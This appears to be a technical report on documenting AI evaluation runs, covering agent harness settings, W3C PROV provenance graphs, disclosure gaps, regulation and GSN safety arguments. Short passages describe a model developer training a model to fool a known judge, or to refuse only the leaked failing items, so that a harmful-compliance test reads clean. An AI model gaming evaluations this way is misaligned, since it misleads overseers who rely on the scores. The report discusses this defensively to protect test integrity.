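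According to *Agent Layer*, a page of the project's documentation, the configuration has a field for replacement tool descriptions. If someone had edited the email tool's description through this field, the saved configuration would contain the new text. But the field is empty by default, and the harness passes the tool definitions to the agent separately, so the saved configuration can stay the same when the tool's developer edits the description. The agent's output includes its calls to the model, so evaluators should be able to recover the description from them.

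cube-harness keeps infrastructure settings in a local file that evaluators are not supposed to commit. A commit therefore can't show which settings a run used, so evaluators should check that the saved experiment does. The project is still in alpha, and its formats may change.

Inspect's logs cover many of the same parts. The converter by Batzner and colleagues reads these logs to get the prompt template, available tools, sequence of solving steps, limits and retry settings.

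ARC Prize's configurations are short and list the model's name, reasoning level and token limits. Tools such as code execution are off by default, and the configuration has to declare any exception. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the software retries invalid structured actions, so a badly formatted move doesn't immediately count against the model. It also trims long outputs and reasoning before sending them to ARC Prize's server, to keep each action's data within 16 KB. The full responses exist only in the local recordings, so those are the files to archive.

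### Command-line agents

Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent, come with their own system prompts, tools and control loops. Evaluators who use them have to rely on the program's version number to identify most of the parts in the table above. Some command-line agents also install updates automatically, so a two-day run could start with one version of the agent and finish with another.

The image digest doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the files present at the start, not what the program downloads later. Evaluators should turn off automatic updates and log the program's version at the start and end of each task. The network restriction in *DatalogBench* would also have blocked updates from any address except the model's.

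The same program can behave differently on two machines if it reads personal settings or instruction files from the user's folders. Some agents also keep notes between sessions. Dreadnode's *Configuration*, the documentation for a security company's test harness, gives an example in which an agent writes to MEMORY.md in its first session and has it available in the second. The second session's result depends on what the agent wrote in the first, so the record should include a copy of the file from the start of each session. The example's configuration also lists the model, the system prompt, the allowed tools, a limit of 30 turns and a budget of $1.

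If a command-line agent reports no served identifier, as in *DatalogBench*, evaluators can sometimes find one by capturing the traffic between the program and the provider. Dreadnode's configuration has a setting to capture the requests. Captured requests contain the system prompt and tool definitions, even if the company doesn't publish them. The responses may include the served identifier. They might also show that the program uses a second, smaller model for side jobs such as summarising, which would need its own entry in the record. If the whole agent runs on the provider's servers, evaluators can't capture this traffic and may be able to record only the product's name and the date.

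## How does the W3C PROV model describe a run?

R1's JSON record lists M, J, the dataset and the settings side by side. People who know how such tests work will realise that J had no part in producing M's answers, but a program can't work this out from the record. A provenance graph makes it explicit by linking every item to the step that used or produced it.

The standard vocabulary for these graphs is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) sets out the data model. It applies to almost anything with a history, and W3C's examples include a second-hand car and a Picasso lost in a plane crash. There are three basic types:

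- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or one version of a model.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

An agent can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the word is broader here than in "AI agent". In R1, the evaluators are an agent and M is an entity.

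PROV describes a run mainly through six relations. Five of them point from something to what it depended on, for example from a result to the activity that produced it. The sixth, wasInvalidatedBy, points forward in time, from an entity to the activity that made it unavailable.

| Relation | Meaning | Example from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| used(a, e) | Activity a began to use entity e | Scoring used J |
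| wasGeneratedBy(e, a) | Activity a finished producing entity e | Generation produced the 500 responses |
| wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1) | Entity e2 is a transformed or updated version of e1, or builds on it | The evaluators reworded an older set of requests to make this one |
| wasAssociatedWith(a, g) | Agent g had a role in activity a | The evaluators ran the scoring |
| wasAttributedTo(e, g) | Agent g bears some responsibility for the existence of entity e | The evaluators answer for the score |
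| wasInvalidatedBy(e, a) | Activity a made entity e unavailable from then on | Provider B replaced the version of J that R1 used |

### R1 in PROV notation

This is R1 in the text notation from W3C's *PROV-N*, without the opening lines that declare prefixes such as "ex":

```
agent(evaluators, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])
entity(harness, [prov:type='prov:Plan', ex:commit="41c7e0da"])

entity(m-large-2026-08-20)
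entity(requests, [ex:sorted_rows_sha256="f2a96c18"])
entity(m-settings, [ex:temperature="1.0", ex:max_tokens="4096"])
entity(responses, [ex:count="500", ex:sha256="6ea2c95f"])

activity(generation, 2026-09-14T09:02:11Z, -)
used(generation, m-large-2026-08-20, -, [prov:role="tested model"])
used(generation, requests, -)
used(generation, m-settings, -)
wasGeneratedBy(responses, generation, -)
wasAssociatedWith(generation, evaluators, harness)

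entity(j-mini-2026-09-14)
entity(grading-prompt, [ex:template_sha256="c07d3f6a"])
entity(score, [ex:complied="12", ex:rate="0.024"])

activity(scoring, -, 2026-09-14T09:41:50Z)
used(scoring, responses, -)
used(scoring, j-mini-2026-09-14, -, [prov:role="judge"])
used(scoring, grading-prompt, -)
wasGeneratedBy(score, scoring, -)
wasAssociatedWith(scoring, evaluators, harness)
```

A hyphen stands for a missing value. Generation has no end time and scoring has no start time because the JSON record gives only the start and end of the whole run.

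The role describes how an activity used an entity, so it belongs to the link between them. If the evaluators later use M to grade another model, M will have the role of judge in that run but will still be the same entity.

The third argument of wasAssociatedWith is the plan, the steps that the agent intended to follow. Here it is the harness at a fixed commit. A hyphen in this position can mean either that there was no plan or that nobody identified it, according to *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013), W3C's companion standard on consistent records.

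### Why generation and scoring are separate

Because generating the responses and scoring them are separate activities, no path leads from the responses to J. If J turns out to be faulty, the evaluators can keep the responses and repeat only the scoring. A single activity that used everything and produced both the responses and the score would make the notation shorter, but it would link the responses to an activity that used J. If J were faulty, a program that followed the links would flag the responses along with the score, and the evaluators might pay for another 500 calls to M unnecessarily.

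W3C illustrates this problem with a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. PROV has no rule for when one entity derives from another, so whoever writes the record has to decide. If the evaluators recorded R1 as a single activity, they could still add wasDerivedFrom links by hand to show what the responses came from, but splitting the activity is easier, and they're less likely to forget it.

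The split is correct only if M receives nothing back from the judge. In *DatalogBench*, the harness ran the agents' programs after each turn and returned errors to the agents, so later answers depended on earlier checks. A correct graph of that test would need more than two steps: it would need an activity for each turn and each check, with every check's output among the inputs of the next turn.

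### Aliases and snapshots

The evaluators requested m-large, and Provider A returned m-large-2026-08-20. PROV can link the two names:

```
specializationOf(m-large-2026-08-20, m-large)
```

An entity that is a specialization of another has all the aspects of that entity and some more specific ones. In W3C's example, the BBC's news page on 23 March 2012 is a specialization of the page in general. The web address stays the same every day, so W3C makes up a dated name for that day's version.

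R1's evaluators had to do the same for J, because Provider B returned only the undated name j-mini. In the graph, j-mini-2026-09-14 means whatever Provider B served under the name j-mini on 14 September. If the evaluators use J again a week later and create j-mini-2026-09-21, they can use PROV's alternateOf relation to link the two entities as versions of the same thing, but the relation doesn't record whether they differ.

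Any attribute that might differ between snapshots belongs on the snapshot rather than the alias, because under De Nies's rules a general entity's attributes also apply to each of its specializations. If someone gives the alias m-large the attribute "compliance rate: 2.4%" after R1, software that applies the rules will assign the same rate to every later snapshot, including untested ones.

When Provider B replaces J, the evaluators can add a line such as this one, with an invented date:

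```
wasInvalidatedBy(j-mini-2026-09-14, -, 2026-10-02T00:00:00Z)
```

In PROV, "invalidated" only means that the entity is no longer available. Earlier uses of J remain legitimate, and the score's file still exists, so the score isn't invalidated. PROV has no relation for recording whether the score is still good evidence.

### Bundles

The graph is itself a document that somebody wrote. PROV can name a set of statements as a bundle and treat the bundle as an entity, so the record can have its own provenance:

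```
entity(r1-record, [prov:type='prov:Bundle'])
wasAttributedTo(r1-record, evaluators)
```

Bundles are most useful when several parties describe the same run. Provider A could publish a bundle about what it served on 14 September, and readers could compare it with the evaluators' bundle and still see who made each claim. Bundles can also connect a converted log to its source. If the evaluators submit R1 to Every Eval Ever, the new record derives from the Inspect log. A wasDerivedFrom link between the two bundles would let readers find the original when the converter has filled in a substitute value.

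### Two queries

**What does this score depend on?** The query starts at the score. It follows wasGeneratedBy to the activity that produced the score, then follows used to everything that activity used. It repeats both steps for each entity it reaches, and stops when no links remain:

```
score
  wasGeneratedBy scoring
    used grading-prompt
    used j-mini-2026-09-14
    used responses
      wasGeneratedBy generation
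        used m-large-2026-08-20
        used requests
        used m-settings
```

The harness is missing from this list, even though its parser and analysis code directly affect the score. The graph contains the harness only as a plan, and the query doesn't follow wasAssociatedWith. PROV's general relation for influence, wasInfluencedBy, doesn't help either. De Nies's rules derive an influence link from an activity to its agent, but none to the plan. The simplest fix is to record the harness as an input as well:

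```
used(generation, harness, -)
used(scoring, harness, -)
```

The list also lacks J's sampling settings and the environment image, because the short version of R1 above omits them. A query finds only what someone recorded, so the score may still depend on items that aren't in the list.

To find which scores depend on judge J, a query follows the same links in the opposite direction. It starts at J, finds the activities that used it, then finds the entities those activities produced, and repeats both steps from those entities. At the end it keeps only the entities that are scores.

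Suppose the evaluators give M's saved responses to a second judge, K, with the same grading prompt, and K marks 16 as compliant. The graph gains an activity that used the old responses and produced a second score of 3.2%. Starting the query from different entities now gives different results:

| Starting point | Activities that used it | Scores found |
|---|---|---|
| J | First scoring | 2.4% |
| K | Second scoring | 3.2% |
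| Grading prompt | Both scorings | 2.4% and 3.2% |
| M | Generation | 2.4% and 3.2%, through the responses |

A query that starts from the alias j-mini finds nothing, because the run used the dated entity and PROV doesn't count specialization as a form of influence. The evaluators have to look up the alias's snapshots first and query from each one.

Both queries find possible dependencies, some of which may not be real. A path through used and wasGeneratedBy doesn't prove influence, as the unused paint shows. Following only wasDerivedFrom links doesn't remove the problem, because PROV doesn't guarantee that these form a chain. If the score derives from the responses and the responses derive from the requests, De Nies's rules don't allow the conclusion that the score derives from the requests. Moreau (2013), one of the editors of *PROV-DM*, wrote on the working group's mailing list that the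 group had no consensus on the matter. The broader query is better for finding out-of-date results, because an unnecessary check usually does less harm than a missed dependency. Separating activities like generation and scoring reduces unnecessary checks.

### Extensions for machine learning and agents

PROV has no types for models, prompts or judges. Several groups have added such types or suggested which fields to record.

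*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes TeMLM-Provenance for clinical language models. It lists minimum fields for eight kinds of event, from extracting patient notes to releasing a model. For an evaluation run, these are the dataset version, the metric definitions, confidence intervals and an audit of errors. A separate rule calls for versions and hashes of data, code and models, which would cover R1's harness and dataset. The minimum fields for an evaluation run don't include a judge or sampling settings. Evaluators could describe J under the metric definitions, but a record of R1 could meet the minimum without naming J. The worked example uses synthetic notes, and its performance figures are explicitly placeholders, so it doesn't test whether the fields are sufficient in practice.

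It does suggest a useful way to handle data that evaluators can't publish. A public bundle contains event logs, hashes and summary statistics, and a private one contains the detailed logs. R1's evaluators could divide their record in the same way.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types for AI agents to PROV. An AIAgent is a kind of PROV agent, and each execution of one of its tools is an activity. Each call to a model is also an activity, which uses a prompt and an AIModel and produces a response. The software creates these nodes automatically once programmers mark each tool's function with one line of code and wrap the model. The wrapper saves each prompt and response with the model's name, provider and parameters.

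Souza and colleagues' example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. As the printer builds a part layer by layer, sensors send data to a physics model, which explores the options for the next layer. Another routine scores the options, and an AI agent that calls GPT-4o picks one. Each decision is also an input to the next, so one bad choice can affect every layer above it. They describe five queries over the provenance graph, two of which are R1's queries on a longer chain. One goes back from a surprising decision to the prompt and response behind it, and the other goes forward from a faulty decision to everything it affected.

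The evaluation is preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the researchers used a workflow that imitates the planned one. They report no measurements of how complete the captured records are. The first version of the software also stores only an identifier and a name for each agent. The data model has fields for the model and tool versions, but until the software fills them in, its record of an agent test would lack the scaffold's commit.

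PROV-AGENT stores the temperature as part of the AIModel, whereas R1's graph has a separate entity for the settings. If a team using PROV-AGENT gave the same model one identifier at two temperatures, De Nies's rules would merge the statements about that identifier and combine their attributes. The model would then have both temperatures, and nobody could tell which applied to which run.

An older extension, PROV-ML, covers machine-learning workflows, especially model training and evaluation. Souza and colleagues regard it as complementary to their work because it doesn't represent AI agents. That isn't a disadvantage for R1, which has no agent.

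Workflow Run RO-Crate packages runs using RO-Crate, a format for bundling research files with a description of them. Under the plan in *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (2021), the package for a run would describe the inputs and outputs of the whole workflow using terms from Schema.org, a general vocabulary for web data. Detailed PROV records would be optional. This keeps the work low for developers of workflow software, but R1's evaluators most need to know that the responses don't depend on J, and only the optional records could show that. The rest of the package would list M, J and the requests as inputs, and the responses and the score as outputs. Leo, Crusoe and colleagues (2023) later devoted a full paper, *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate*, to recording runs in this format.

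### What PROV leaves open

PROV requires almost no fields. An entity needs only an identifier, so `entity(score)` is valid PROV even though it doesn't include how the score was produced. PROV also doesn't define the meaning of attributes that users add. If one team calls a field "sha256" and another calls it "digest", PROV software can follow both teams' links but can't determine that the two fields mean the same thing. Teams that want to exchange evaluation records therefore need a shared list of fields as well as PROV.

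Users choose the level of detail. R1's graph has two activities, but the evaluators could record each of the 1,000 model calls as its own activity, with a separate entity for every request, response and verdict, for a total of about 2,500 nodes. If someone found a mistake in request 17, the detailed graph would show that it affected one response and one verdict, while the short graph would flag all 500 responses. A compromise is to keep the short graph and store the links between items in a file, since each request already has an identifier.

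The short graph also simplifies the order of events. Under PROV's rules, nobody can use an entity before it is complete, so all 500 responses should exist before scoring uses any of them. A harness that sends each response to J as soon as it arrives breaks this order, but PROV's validity check wouldn't detect that, because it ignores clock times and checks only the order that the statements imply.

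The check also does not establish that a record is true. De Nies compares validity to logical consistency. A record fails if its statements imply that the scoring used the responses before they existed, but a record that gives M's temperature as 0 when the real value was 1 still passes. The check is only a recommendation, so software can follow the standard without it.

### Is a flat log enough for one team?

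A flat log is probably enough for a team that runs tests like R1. Every run has the same two steps, so the team already knows that the judge affects only the score. They can find the scores that depend on J by searching their records for "j-mini". A short script could turn each JSON record into a PROV graph later, because the same fields always go with the same activity.

The log becomes inadequate when one run uses the output of another. The record of K's scoring might name K and the grading prompt but refer to M's responses only as a file, so a search for M would miss the 3.2% score. The evaluators could copy M's details into the new record, but they would then have to remember to correct any mistake in both places. It is better for each record to list the digest of every input. K's record would list 6ea2c95f as an input and R1's record lists it as an output, so the flat log would already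 contain a graph that a program can follow from one record to the other.

Laitinen Imanov and colleagues likewise allow provenance to be stored in ordinary tables or JSON files as well as graph stores. They warn that adding provenance to an existing system can be expensive, so a team should record input and output digests from the start, even if it never uses PROV's notation.

PROV itself becomes worthwhile when several organisations have to combine their records, such as when a provider, an evaluation team and an auditor each hold part of the history. Each can keep its own logs and export them using the same PROV relations. The prov library for Python can create these records, so nobody has to write the notation by hand. Agreeing on names is likely to be the hard part, because a query can't link one organisation's records to another's if they use different identifiers for the same model.

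## How much do published results disclose, and what do rules require?

An outsider can check R1 only if its evaluators publish enough of the record. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked a large collection of public results for a few basic settings and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one. A setting missing from the collection may still be in the original paper.

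### The Evaluation Cards audit

Evaluation Cards is a public tool that combines results from the Every Eval Ever database with descriptions of the tests and models. On 4 June 2026 it contained 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 tests, from 30 organisations. The results came from converted harness logs, scraped leaderboards and direct contributions. English-language tests and the largest models are over-represented.

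The researchers grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric. They checked each one for the settings they consider the minimum for repeating a run. These are the temperature, the maximum number of tokens and, for agent tests, an evaluation plan and limits.

| Field | Share of combinations without it |
|---|---|
| Maximum tokens | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan (agent tests only) | 100% |
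| Evaluation limits (agent tests only) | 100% |
| At least one required field | 96.5% |

Results for well-known models and tests are no more complete. Of the 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, 95% lacked the temperature or the token cap, as did 98% of the 5,079 results on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

The gap was widest for developers. The collection had results from both the model's developer and a third party for 180 pairs of model and test. On average, developers' entries filled 0.0% of the two basic fields, compared with 16.6% for third parties' entries. The third-party figure is consistent with 30 of the 180 entries having both settings and the other 150 having neither.

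The minimum doesn't include seeds, hardware or the judge. If R1's evaluators published only M's name, the score, the temperature and the token cap, their entry would pass without any mention of J. So the 3.5% of combinations that passed may not be repeatable, and the audit's main figures don't show how often evaluators name their judge.

### Missing from the database or missing altogether?

Many of the gaps seem to have arisen while results were being collected for the database. The token cap is missing from 95.6% of combinations, the temperature from 93.9%, and at least one setting from 96.5%, so at least 93.0% lack both the token cap and the temperature (95.6 + 93.9 − 96.5). Entries usually have either both settings or neither. Scraping would produce this pattern, since a typical leaderboard has a column for the score and none for the settings.

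One of the paper's examples, an entry for GPT-4o on a set of tests from Stanford's HELM, shows how a setting can get lost. The entry gives a mean score of 0.634 and links to a file of summary scores, but lists both HELM's version and the model's host as "unknown". HELM's own run files contain the sampling settings and every request. The missing information very probably exists, but whoever made the entry took only the summary.

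Some settings are missing because they don't apply. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and the MMLU implementations that compare probabilities have neither a temperature nor a token cap. Under the audit's rule, even a complete record of such a run would count as having a gap.

The comparison between developers and third parties has the same weakness. A developer's score probably enters the database from an announcement or a leaderboard, whereas an independent evaluator can upload a harness log that includes the settings. A common cause like this seems a more likely explanation for an average of exactly 0.0% across 180 pairs than many separate decisions to withhold the temperature. Batzner and colleagues label every entry in their database as either documentation, which includes scraped scores, or an evaluation run. If Reuel and colleagues broke their figures down by this label,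 readers could see how much of the gap remains among evaluation runs.

The collection isn't a random sample of public results. Reuel and colleagues say that it doesn't cover all of them, and that the results outside it probably differ from those inside in ways they haven't modelled. It may not contain everything in its main source, the database of Batzner and colleagues. They counted more than 200,000 results there a month earlier, about twice as many as in the collection, though the two teams may count differently.

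The audit shows that people who look up scores in public databases will almost never find the settings there, and these are the people most likely to compare scores from different sources. It doesn't show that 96.5% of evaluators keep their settings secret. For readers without a technical background, Evaluation Cards reports a missing setting as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." That wording is too strong, because a policymaker could conclude that the evaluators failed to document their test, when we only know that the database has no copy of the documentation.

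Papers have gaps too, such as the missing model snapshots in the comparison of judge designs and the missing scaffold versions in the CORE-Bench results. These papers aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common such gaps are. To estimate that, researchers could pick 200 results at random, search each one's paper, appendix, system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) and code, and mark every field as found, not found or not applicable. The estimate would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. The researchers should also look for the judge's version and prompt, which probably matter more than the temperature for a test like R1.

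### Thin documentation and conflicting scores

Reuel and colleagues also report that the median test has only 10.7% of the documentation it should have, which corresponds to three of the 28 fields in their schema. Most of the other fields come from descriptions of the tests that a language model writes from papers and data repositories. The collection has these descriptions for only 211 of the 635 tests. Among the tests in GPT-5's profile, documentation is 93% complete for the 64 with a description and 11% complete for the others.

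The measure therefore mostly shows whether the software has processed a test. Two thirds of the tests have no description, so the median test is one of them. A test with a long and careful paper could still have a completeness of 11% until somebody generates its description. The field for whether a test is still maintained is empty for every test. It exists only in Evaluation Cards and depends on developers volunteering the information.

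The third main finding is more useful for R1 because it concerns independent checks. Of 49,865 pairs of model and test, 98.2% had results from only one party. Scores from different parties differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporting party, and in 51.9% of the 181 cases in which several organisations had scores for the same metric. The higher figure is the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from a small and unusual part of the collection.

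Some of those disagreements are probably not real, because the threshold doesn't account for random variation between runs and the software sometimes misidentifies names. Before comparing scores, the software has to work out that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" are the same model, and it has to match the names of tests and metrics in the same way. In a manual check of 200 names of each kind, it was right about 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of tests. If it merges two different tests, their scores will appear to conflict.

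The most extreme example in the paper is Llama 3.2, for which Hugging Face reported 20.9% on MMLU-Pro and Arcadia Impact, another evaluator, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different sizes. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations, which is harder to explain this way. A reader would need all three run records to find out why the scores differ.

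Independent results seem to be more common for safety tests. Only 0.8% of the reporting on safety tests came from developers alone, compared with 15.1% for agent tests. This could be good news for tests like R1, or the database may be missing developers' own safety results, many of which appear in long PDFs.

### Reasons for leaving things out

Some omissions are deliberate and sensible. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends maximum openness by default but lists three things evaluators may need to withhold: dangerous test content, methods of attack, and test questions that could end up in training data.

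**Dangerous content.** A test of whether a model can help build a chemical weapon may contain correct instructions for building one. ISED advises evaluators to describe how they made and validated such a dataset, and perhaps to publish synthetic examples, without releasing the dataset. R1's evaluators can also publish the dataset's digest. The grading guidance needs the same care as the requests, because guidance that describes a correct answer can contain the same dangerous instructions.

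If the evaluators publish a separate digest for every item, anyone who guesses the wording of a request can confirm the guess by hashing it. A separate digest of each multiple-choice answer gives no protection, since a reader can hash A, B, C and D and see which one matches. A single digest of the whole dataset avoids this problem, because a reader would have to guess every row correctly at once.

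If a test uses jailbreaks, publishing a full record would show readers how to misuse the model. ISED suggests sending these details securely to the developer or to government institutes. R1 uses plain requests, so this reason for withholding details doesn't apply to it.

**Contamination.** Models trained on published test questions score higher on them without getting better at new ones. ISED doubts that holding back a small share of the questions is enough, because developers could use the published ones to generate similar training data. How much to hold back is still unsettled. A test can be both dangerous and easy to contaminate. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI held back the data of DualChem, its set of 600 chemistry questions with possible harmful uses, so that models would not have seen them before.

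Filling in forms takes time, and Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have often ignored earlier documentation schemes for this reason. This is a fair objection to long questionnaires, but it doesn't justify omitting the temperature, which the common harnesses log automatically. Checking a log for anything sensitive before publishing it takes the most work, and evaluators can avoid most of that work by publishing only the header.

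A developer that tests an unreleased model may not want to reveal its internal names or its scaffold, for commercial reasons. It could still publish an arbitrary identifier for each version, so that readers could tell whether two results came from the same version.

None of these reasons justifies leaving out the token cap or the harness's commit when the harness is public. Whether to name the judge is slightly harder to decide, because if M's developer knows that J does the grading, it could train M to produce answers that J marks as refusals. But evaluators can guard against this by regrading a sample with a second, unannounced judge, and readers can't interpret R1 without knowing what graded it.

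ISED's main answer to these conflicts is to give different audiences different levels of detail. For R1, the layers might look like this:

| Part of the record | Public | Government institutes | M's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of M and J, settings, commit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digest of the dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grading prompt | If it contains nothing dangerous | Yes | Same as the public |
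| The 500 requests | A few harmless examples | Yes | Only the 12 that M complied with |
| The 12 harmful answers | No | Yes | Yes |

The developer needs the 12 failures to fix M, but it could also contaminate the test by training M on them. If it trains M to refuse exactly those 12 requests, a second run of the same 500 requests could find no failures even though M still complies with 2.4% of new requests. After sharing the 12, the evaluators should replace them before testing M again.

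### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act is binding law. As adopted in 2024, its Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class, to document their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. The annex doesn't mention judge models, harness versions or software environments. Developers must give regulators the documentation on request, but the Act doesn't require them to publish it, so a developer could comply fully without adding anything to the public databases.

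The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. A developer probably couldn't demonstrate reproducibility for a test like R1 without keeping the judge's version and prompt, so the Code may in effect require these records even though the annex doesn't name them.

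This description of the Code comes from *Best Practice* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote in July 2026 as guidance for third-party evaluators. The Network, which brings together nine countries and the EU, makes more detailed requests of its own. It asks evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, and to record the model version, provider, code commit, sampling settings, prompt templates and scoring configuration. It also asks them to note whether the model's safeguards were on, which isn't explicit in R1's record.

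Two of its requests cover things that a record of a single run easily misses. It asks for a label on each log that shows whether the log comes from debugging, development or the final test. Without one, a reader who finds three logs of R1 can't tell which produced the published score. It also asks evaluators who adjust their prompts to write down each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

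Under the guidance, evaluators should record and retain these details, but they needn't publish them. The guidance doesn't call for package versions or image digests. It also formally excludes R1. It covers automated tests of capability and lists refusal testing and measurements of how models tend to behave as out of scope. Agent tests are out of scope too, although the Network says that many of the practices apply to them. The audit found no evaluation plans or limits at all for the agent test results.

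ISED's post is also non-binding, but it covers all kinds of evaluation and deals with what to share. It is the more explicit of the two about judges:

| Document | Binding? | Judge | Harness | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Yes | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| International Network | No | Logs and scoring configuration | Commit of the code | Logged interactions, but no image or package versions |
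| ISED | No | Prompt and model version | Code or formula for the metric | Not named |

The main US document is NIST AI 800-2, on automated tests of language models. Its use is voluntary, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST published the first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose and run tests, including tests of AI agents, and how to analyse and report the results. The International Network based its own guidance on the draft and was still linking to that first version in July.

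NIST has since moved on to other kinds of evaluation. In November 2026 it released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments on a draft about measuring how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it. Comments are open until 22 February 2027. A separate NIST pilot project is drafting a standard for public documentation of models and datasets, with lists of fields that developers should or could include. NIST plans to submit the draft to a standards organisation, which may change it.

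Researchers have also proposed voluntary formats, including STREAM and Eval Factsheets. Reuel and colleagues classify both as partial reporting frameworks with no format for data from individual runs. They think most such proposals have not been put into practice because they came without software to fill them in. This fits the audit, where the reported settings probably come mainly from harness logs rather than forms.

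If R1's evaluators are independent of M's developer, none of these documents requires them to name J, because the binding rules apply to developers and the guidance for evaluators is optional. A company that wants to use R1 in a safety argument would therefore have to ask for the judge's version and prompt, preferably in the contract and before the run, because Provider B may replace J afterwards.

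## How is a run record linked to a safety argument?

To cite R1 in a safety argument, a company has to state which claim R1 supports and where readers can find the record. Safety engineers often write such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents them as diagrams of boxes and arrows. The notation originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a British association of safety engineers, defines its elements. Five of them matter for R1:

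| Element | Content | Example from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, written as a full sentence | M complies with fewer than 5% of harmful requests |
| Strategy | The reasoning that connects a goal to the goals below it | Argue from a measured rate to the true rate |
| Context | Information that fixes what a claim is about | "M" means the snapshot m-large-2026-08-20 |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The product's system prompt doesn't make M comply more often |
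| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | Result in the run record of R1 |

In GSN, the evidence node is called a "solution". A solution makes no claim, so SCSC requires its text to be a noun phrase. "R1 shows that M is safe" would break this rule because it is a claim, which belongs in a goal, where readers can dispute it.

### The argument for R1

In the text version below, indentation replaces the arrows. G stands for goal, S for strategy, C for context, A for assumption and Sn for solution.

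```
G1  The company can release M without unacceptable risk
  S1  Argue from how often M complies and how much harm follows
    G2  M complies with fewer than 5% of harmful requests
      C1  "M" means m-large-2026-08-20, served by Provider A
      C2  The grading guidance defines "complies"
      S2  Argue from a measured rate to the true rate
        A1  The product's system prompt doesn't make M comply more often
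        G4  R1's interval for "complied" verdicts ends below 5%
          Sn1  Result in the run record of R1
        G5  J catches at least 83% of M's harmful answers
          Sn2  Validation study of J
        G6  The 500 requests are typical of users' harmful requests
          Sn3  Coverage study of the requests
    G3  Serious harm is unlikely if M complies with fewer than 5%
        (undeveloped)
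```

"Undeveloped" means the author has intentionally left G3 without support. A real argument would need a lot of support for G3, because even one harmful answer could be too many if it explains how to make a weapon.

R1's record supports only G4, a narrow claim about what the run measured. SCSC considers it best practice for the goal directly above a solution to be an unambiguous statement about the evidence. If Sn1 were directly under G2, readers could easily miss that the step from J's verdicts to M's behaviour depends on J and on the choice of requests.

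### Why a PDF or a bare score is not enough

If Sn1 contained only "compliance rate: 2.4%", a reader who later found the 3.2% from judge K's regrading couldn't tell from the node whether somebody had made a mistake or used another judge. Both figures are compliance rates for M on the same requests, but the 3.2% doesn't support G4, because its interval extends above 5%.

According to Adelard, which sells a safety-argument editor called ASCE, a solution node usually summarises a report and links to it. That works well for human readers, and evaluators should keep the report. But a report on M might describe a trial run, R1, and K's regrading in three separate chapters. SCSC advises authors to cite the exact section they rely on, and to avoid citing whole documents where possible.

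Even an exact page reference leaves two problems. First, someone could replace the file at the same address, and the argument would look the same as before. A digest of the PDF would reveal this. Second, the digest wouldn't reveal that Provider B had updated J, and a program can't reliably search a folder of reports for every claim that depends on J, so the company would have to rely on someone remembering which reports to open.

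This matters more for a safety argument than for a report that people read once. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, describes the safety case as a document that lasts from the start of development until the system is decommissioned. M could be in use for years after the evaluators who ran R1 have moved to other jobs.

### Attaching the record

The remedy is to store a few structured fields with the evidence node. GSN doesn't prescribe a file format for them, so this is one possible design, with an invented digest:

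```json
{
  "id": "Sn1",
  "statement": "Result in the run record of R1",
  "supports": "G4",
  "record": "runs/R1.json",
  "record_sha256": "a4c81e57",
  "field": "result.high",
  "required": "below 0.05"
}
```

The digest has to be in the node because a record can't contain its own digest. Adding it would change the record and therefore the digest.

A program can now check the bottom of the argument in three steps. First, it hashes the record and compares the result with the digest in the node. Second, it reads `result.high` and confirms that its value, 0.041, is below 0.05. Third, it compares the served identifier in the record with C1. In GSN, context applies to the whole argument below the goal it is attached to, so evidence about any other snapshot of M would not belong under G2. R1 passes because all 500 calls returned m-large-2026-08-20.

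If R1 had tested an older snapshot, the company would have to rerun the test or weaken the claim. SCSC warns authors that their evidence may relate to a different version of the system and asks them to limit their claims accordingly.

### Claims that the record cannot support

The accuracy of J's grading and the relevance of the 500 requests are separate claims with their own evidence, G5 and G6.

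The 83% in G5 comes from R1's interval. Before rounding, the upper end is 4.15%, which is a limit on how often J says "complied". If J misses some harmful answers, M's true rate is higher. Suppose that J catches a share s of them and never mistakes a refusal for compliance. Then

true rate = rate of "complied" verdicts / s

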